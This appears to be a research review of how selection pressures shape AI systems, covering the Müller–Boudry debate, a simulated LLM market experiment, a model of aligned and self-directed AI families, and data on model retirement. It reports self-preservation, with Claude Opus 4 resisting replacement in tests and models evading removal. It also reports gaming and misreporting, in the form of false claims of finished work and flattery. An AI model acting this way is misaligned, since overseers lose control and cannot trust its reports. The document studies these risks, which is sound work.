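Müller and colleagues doubt that people can keep directing the selection of AI systems as breeders do with animals and crops. Farmers selected cows for their milk and maize for its size, which made neither harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other species largely because they have more of it. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to email and servers has many more ways to get around its operators.

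Another objection is that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a common plan. Because the people modifying AI systems have different aims, all the systems are less likely to develop the same trait, and any harm would come from what people wanted rather than from blind evolution.

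Even if this reply is right, harmful traits could spread. The reply also makes the distinction between blind and deliberate selection seem less important, because people can select for a trait without wanting it. A company that keeps whichever assistant customers use most may end up with one that flatters them, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

The two sides also disagree about how close current techniques are to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which software agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that human-made coding tests still largely determine which agents produce new versions.

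They agree that feral AI would be hard to remove, because imperfect control favors whatever can evade it. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading through computer networks, and 1,000 of them are hard to find. Each cleanup removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-find ones. After one cleanup, 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hard-to-find ones remain. After two, about 100 and 250 remain. Almost all the copies are gone, but most of those left to multiply are hard to find. Boudry expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

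In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that such uncertainty is a reason to act early, since the worst outcomes could include the collapse of society. They also argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. As evidence that the danger is near, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

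Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that extreme caution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He also argues that language models do not deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose markings fool predators leaves more offspring, but he does not think a deployed model's future depends on whether it fools anyone.

That last claim seems too strong. Suppose half of all AI assistants sometimes report work as finished when it isn't. If customers notice and drop 30 percent of these assistants a year, compared with 10 percent of the honest ones, the dishonest share falls from 50 to 22 percent in five years. If customers don't notice, and the false reports make the assistants seem faster, customers might drop only 8 percent of them a year, and the dishonest share would rise to 53 percent over the same period. Boudry would be right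 only in the first case, so the answer depends on how well customers can check the work.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the danger than about policy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In another response to the paper, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but point out that regulators cannot use it until someone defines measurable thresholds.

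Much of this exchange concerns whether selection would make AI systems selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that emphasis in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous". In an experiment published in October 2026, selection spread an undesirable trait among agents that were not pursuing their own interests.

### A simulated market

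That experiment, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), used populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the model rewrote that agent's prompt with some variation.

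At these prices, an agent broke even if it answered 80 percent of the problems correctly in the first market, or used 100 tokens per answer in the second. The original agents averaged 37 percent correct and about 310 tokens per answer, so they lost more than 200 units a round in both markets and would probably last about five rounds.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition. The last column shows how much of the final population descended from the most successful of the 20 original agents.

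| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Largest family in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

Where tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed even though there was no reward for wrong answers. The model is better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. By the last rounds, the markets' prompts had diverged. Some included instructions to double-check calculations, while others began "You are a silent calculator".

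Individual agents in the token market did not become especially durable. Even in the last round, they used 160 tokens on average, for a loss of 60 units. Agents kept going bankrupt, but the prompts of the more successful ones persisted in modified form. In eight of the ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single original agent.

### What the neutral condition shows

The model might have changed the prompts in a particular direction whenever it rewrote them, whether or not the market favored that direction. To check for this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, their program removed two agents at random and replaced them with modified copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but no prompt had an advantage.

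Accuracy and token use both rose in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant, but both suggest that the model tends to write more elaborate prompts. This tendency could account for as much as half of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market that punished errors. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use fell there despite any such tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the increase in token use in the market that punished errors.

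The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no information about how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the payment rule either. Like Alchian's travelers, the agents left at the end seemed to have responded to their environment only because the others had gone.

The researchers decided what the market would reward, so this is closer to a breeder scenario with a badly chosen criterion than to an ecosystem. Most customers would stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some kinds of work people cannot or do not check the results.

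The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, and the agents could not trade or communicate. The researchers adjusted some of the settings, including the instruction for rewriting prompts, after a pilot study. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, although most real customers would in effect charge for both.

Most importantly, the token market selected for low cost, not self-preservation. Its agents had no way to resist removal, so the experiment could not test whether selection would favor agents that resisted it. The experiment shows that selection can spread a trait customers would not want, which is only part of what Hendrycks predicted.

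### When selection could favor helpful AI

Selection might also favor AI systems that help people, even when helping leaves them fewer resources for copying themselves. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model families of AI systems whose members share a model and infrastructure. Each member is either aligned, using part of its resources to provide a service to people, or self-directed, using all of them to copy itself. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment.

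Helping people slows the growth of a family of AI systems in normal times. But because its members share so much, a single failure can disable all of them at once, and they may then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the members that helped, alignment makes a family more likely to recover from such a failure.

Suppose a self-directed member produces 1.5 copies in a normal generation and an aligned one produces 10 percent fewer. Suppose also that a shared failure occurs in 2 percent of generations, after which people restore every aligned member and no self-directed ones.

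| Aligned share of the family | Copies per member, normal generation | Copies per member, shared failure | Average long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Dies out |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 41% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 34% |

The self-directed family grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. The mixed family loses four-fifths of its members in each failure but recovers quickly. After 100 generations and two failures, the mixed family is about 170 times as large as a fully aligned family that started at the same size.

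Lo and Zhao derive the aligned share that selection favors. If people offer only restoration after failures, and no extra rewards in normal times, it is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure and *c* is the share of resources that helping costs. People restore an aligned member with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is greater than one half. The family's own capacity to restore its members is *a*, and the human capacity is *h*.

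The first term is the value of the insurance. In the example it is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent, and nothing is subtracted from it because people choose perfectly and the family cannot restore itself. The second term is subtracted to account for human mistakes, since self-directed members that people restore by accident get the benefit without giving anything up. The third is subtracted to account for self-restoration, which makes human help less valuable.

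This gives two thresholds beyond which selection favors no alignment at all:

- **Targeting.** If people are not accurate enough in choosing whom to restore, helping them does not pay. In the example, they need an accuracy above about 86 percent, even if the family depends on them completely.
- **Autonomy.** If a family can restore itself well enough, it no longer needs to earn human help. In the example, this happens once its own capacity reaches about 20 percent of the human capacity, even if people choose perfectly.

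The thresholds interact. At 95 percent accuracy, the favored share falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent, and it reaches zero once the family has only 13 percent of the human capacity.

Selection can also push a population toward these thresholds. A family may do better by putting resources into its own recovery than by helping people. Even if it does not, growth in the number of AI systems leaves less human help for each one when the total is fixed, so whatever capacity they have of their own matters more. People may also stop choosing systems carefully, because checking which ones have been helpful takes effort while everyone shares the benefits.

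The result could change if people reward aligned members in normal times. Lo and Zhao find that when these rewards are large enough to offset what members lose by helping, selection favors a fully aligned family. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI, which spreads because it does what customers want. The rewards still have to go to systems that are actually aligned. When people judge alignment imperfectly, strong penalties can favor systems that only appear aligned or that evade control.

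Lo and Zhao show that selection can favor having some aligned members in a family, but too few to prevent the self-directed members from harming people. They also assume that a family's members act independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If all members did the same thing in each generation, mixing would offer no protection, and selection would favor either always helping or never helping.

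The 2 percent failure rate and 10 percent disadvantage are illustrative, not measured. To compare real systems with the thresholds, researchers would need to know how often whole families of models fail together, how much helping people disadvantages them, and which models their owners restore.

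## Which AI models and products last in the market

Companies publish the release and retirement dates of individual AI models. With these dates and usage records, we can examine whether the findings about firms and agencies also hold for AI systems.

### Companies, products, models and prompts

The answer depends on the unit of selection, because each unit begins, ends and spreads in a different way.

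| Unit | Founding | Death | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | It starts operating | It closes, or another company absorbs it | Former employees start a similar company |
| Product, such as a chatbot | The company opens it to customers | The company withdraws it | Rivals imitate it |
| Model | The developer releases it | The provider retires it or, if people can download it, the last user stops running it | Others download and modify it, or train new models on its answers |
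| Prompt and surrounding software | A developer writes it | The developer deletes or replaces it | Someone reuses it in another application |

Even a single model can have several end dates, depending on what counts as retirement. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. It soon restored the model for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could still use it in their customized chatbots until April 3. Developers can use it in their own software until January 14, 2027. GPT-4o's lifespan is therefore 15, 21, 23 or 32 months, while ChatGPT continued throughout.

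A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Copies may survive on a few private computers for decades, and no register would record when the last one disappeared.

### Whether old models die first

endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists the stable models that OpenAI offers to developers, with their release and shutdown dates. The table uses those dates to calculate death rates for the year ending November 26, 2026. It divides the number of shutdowns by the total time that models of each age were available during that year. Two models available for six months each, for example, add up to one model-year.

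| Age of model | Model-years | Shutdowns | Yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 22 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 6 to 12 months | 18 | 11 | 0.62 |
| 1 to 2 years | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Over 2 years | 11 | 5 | 0.45 |

The overall retirement rate is 0.40 a year, about ten times that of the US government agencies that Lewis studied. The youngest models are by far the least likely to be retired, so there is no liability of newness here. This is largely due to company policy. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialized variants, so it can hardly retire a model soon after release.

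After the first six months, a model's age makes no clear difference to its chance of being shut down. There were only 26 shutdowns, and 18 of them fell on two days, so the data reflect only a few decisions. The kind of model may matter more than its age. All twelve models shut down within a year were variants for chat or coding, or versions of the video generator Sora 2. The general-purpose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each lasted more than three and a half years.

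The data also leave out models that OpenAI trained but never released. If many of these failed internal tests, a model's risk of being dropped may be highest before release, much as many attempts to start a firm fail before anyone registers it.

Nine models in the list were over two years old and still available. OpenAI had set shutdown dates for five of them. The other four were a model that detects harmful content and three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, so a customer who changes models has to convert its whole archive again. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer argued that embedding models should stay available for a long time and be shut down only with a year's notice. Embedding models may therefore last because customers' archives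 depend on them, even if newer ones work better.

### How long users stay

A model that is safe from retirement can still lose its users. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. They analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, but not the text itself. For each model, they followed monthly cohorts of users and measured the share that returned in later months.

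Most users left quickly. The May 2025 cohort of Claude 4 Sonnet and the June 2025 cohort of Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most loyal, but each kept only about 40 percent of its users in the fifth month, equivalent to losing about 17 percent a month. Later cohorts of both models kept a smaller share of their users. GPT-4o Mini's only loyal cohort was from its launch month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had one.

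Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They suggest that a model keeps the users whose problem it is the first to solve, because they build their software around it. But early users may also stay because they have more work for the model, and later users may leave because newer rivals soon appear. Retention figures cannot separate these explanations. Customers who leave OpenRouter to buy the same model directly from its developer are also counted as lost.

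A model can stay popular without keeping its users, as long as new users keep arriving. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost about 15 cents per million tokens, had poor retention but was among the most heavily used models in the study. Similarly, an organizational form with a high death rate can persist if new organizations of that form are founded often enough.

Price seems to matter less than one might expect. Across all models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But better models tend to cost more, so this comparison is weak evidence of how customers choose between two models of equal quality.

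Older models can also remain in use alongside their successors. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests to downloadable models served by hosting companies in the last quarter of 2025. The older DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received 32 percent of the requests shown, compared with about 25 percent for the newer V3.2. Customers also kept using Qwen2.5-72B after the release of Qwen3.

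Li and colleagues suggest that customers keep a version because they have already tested it and adjusted their prompts to it. They caution that a single quarter's data cannot show how quickly one version replaces another. Their sample also came from only one service, AI Ping.

The reliability of these models depends partly on which provider hosts them. Of the 29 providers in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, and providers of the same model differed in speed, error handling and how much text they accepted. Customers could raise the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90 percent, compared with its developer's own service, by choosing among providers. Customers may therefore leave an unreliable provider but keep using the same model. None of these studies measured whether more reliable models have lower death rates, so they leave Hannan and Freeman's first assumption untested.

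### Shorter lives in science

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) used scientific papers to follow models over a longer period. She started with about 108,500 papers that cited one of 62 language models, then used another model to identify those that had used the cited model in their research. She defined a model's lifespan as how long its yearly use stayed above half its peak.

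Model lifespans were 23 percent shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released four years after another would last about a third as long. Use of the 2019 models peaked after about four years, and use of the 2023 models after about a year and a half.

The trend may partly reflect when the study ended. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, so a recent model could be included only if it peaked early. She tested for this by requiring longer observation periods, and the trend weakened only slightly. Estimates for recent models still depend on fitting a curve to a few yearly totals.

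After Trišović accounted for release year, whether people could download a model's weights made little difference to its lifespan. Downloaded weights can't be recalled, which may keep a model available but doesn't keep scientists interested in it. Their loss of interest looks more like obsolescence than senescence, because the weights stay the same while better models appear.

Other researchers may need a retired model long after most users have left. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical abstracts. In 42 percent of them, the model was already retired when the paper appeared or had a retirement date within the next two years. Of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement. The 42 percent share must now be higher, because the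 analysis treated GPT-4o, which appeared in about 1,300 papers, as having no retirement date.

### What customers do when a model closes

How developers respond when a model is retired can show whether models or their customers are slow to change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application away from a retired model. The search returned 22,555 matches, of which 3,933 concerned OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models that had already been shut down. Two coders checked a sample, and after correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that developers made 82 percent of the moves after the shutdown date.

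The coders classified only 40 percent of the late moves as repairs to software in use and another 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82 percent figure is not the share of applications that had broken. Some failures were easy to miss, though, such as a dog-breed identification application that returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice probably helps developers switch on time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89 percent of moves away from its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants, and only 13 percent of moves came late. But developers had to rewrite their code to replace those tools, which may have made them plan ahead. For one of OpenAI's vision models, 97 percent of moves came late despite six months' notice.

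The delay is surprising because most changes were small. In a typical application that used the model only through prompts, the developer added six lines of code. About 93 percent of all moves simply replaced the old model's name with a new one, and only about 8 percent of the descriptions mentioned changes to prompts. Many prompts therefore seem to stay in use after developers replace the models they were written for.

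Replacing a model is much harder when customers have adapted it. Applications with fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular task) typically needed almost 700 new lines of code. A customer may be slow to switch because it has invested in a model, or because nobody has got around to changing one line. Hannan and Freeman's theory mainly concerns resistance from an organization's structure, so it fits the fine-tuned applications better.

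About 70 percent of the developers who named a replacement for their retired model stayed with the same company, and only 8 percent switched to another. Most of the rest added a second provider. A company can adapt by retiring some of its models, as a hospital chain can by closing clinics, so we can infer little about its chances of survival from the rate at which it retires them.

Kim's data do not include applications whose developers never replaced the retired model, because the search could detect only changes. Some of those applications were probably abandoned when the model was retired.

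### Whether buyers reward unchanging behavior

Selection can favor unchanging models only if other models change. OpenAI offered developers two fixed versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024, and another that followed its updates to ChatGPT. It closed the changing version after 18 months, while the August and November versions will have lasted 29 and 26 months by January 2027.

This fits the idea that selection favors reliability, but it's weak evidence. OpenAI promises shorter notice for chat variants, so that policy could produce the difference even if customers had no preference. A better test would compare how many customers stop using fixed and changing versions of the same model at the same price, but none of these studies did that.

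Some business customers value continuity. OpenAI offers temporary access to older models for organizations whose work depends on them (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). But only 4.5 percent of the changes in Kim's data mentioned a set of tests of the application's behavior. Many developers may pay more attention to whether their software runs than to whether the new model gives the same answers.

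### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users object strongly when a familiar model disappears. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with this hashtag from 6,270 accounts on the social network X.

Of the posts that Wu could interpret, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Wu classified the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, and assigned up to two reasons to each of these. About 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent appealed to users' rights, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. These figures describe the campaign's supporters, who wrote about ten posts each, rather than GPT-4o's users in general.

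OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational warmth. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. On January 29, 2026, the company gave about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates how many people liked the model, because only paying users had regained access and they had to select it instead of the default.

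The campaign added about six months to GPT-4o's life in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So the features users wanted could outlast the model where they first found them. Hodgson and Knudsen would call this generative selection, because the company copied a successful trait into new models.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, training a model to please users can make it harder to retire, because users who value it will try to keep it even if the model never tries to preserve itself.

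Such attachment seems to delay a model's retirement only if enough people share it or the company has another reason to listen. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says the company retires older models with limited usage to serve newer ones better. In May 2026, for example, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. No comparable study covers users who liked those models but did not campaign to keep them, so we can't tell how much difference campaigning usually makes.

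### Models that nobody can recall

Users of a downloadable model do not have to persuade its developer to keep it available. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee warned about American companies' use of downloadable Chinese models. The committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies adopt these models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with American ones.

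The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. Their foreword says that replacing this kind of hardware takes several years and billions of dollars, while replacing AI models can take months of work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mistakenly reports the hardware figures as the time and cost of removing the models.

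Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. A developer can modify and rename a model, then put it into a product that another company uses without knowing where the model came from. Smalley reports that the committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Without such lists, researchers can't measure how long downloaded models stay in use, and a government that bans a model can't check whether companies have stopped using it.

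A model can spread this way without being able to copy itself. Developers copy it because it is useful, and it remains in products because nobody notices it or wants to pay to remove it. Its makers may want other countries to depend on it, as the committees say China's government does, but that motive is theirs, not the model's.

### Retired models that still exist

Retirement need not be permanent for a model that only its developer can run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public. It says it cannot offer all the models to customers, because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them.

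One reason for these commitments is that some Claude models have acted to avoid replacement in tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and, when it had no acceptable way to prevent its replacement, behaved in ways that Anthropic considered harmful. These tests suggest that a model might try to persist, but they don't show that such behavior has ever delayed a real retirement.

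Claude Opus 3 is the clearest case of a model that remained available after its official retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic did this because many users and researchers valued the model's character. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure. It also expressed a wish to share its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a place to publish essays, so a model's stated preferences can affect what happens after retirement.

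To find out whether a drive to persist affects how long a model lasts, researchers would need to compare models that are similar in cost, quality and popularity but differ in how strongly they resist replacement. They would also need to know why the company retired each one. Companies do not publish enough about these decisions to make the comparison possible.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its other models for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keep those models publicly available. If the company closes, the models' survival may depend on who takes over the weights.
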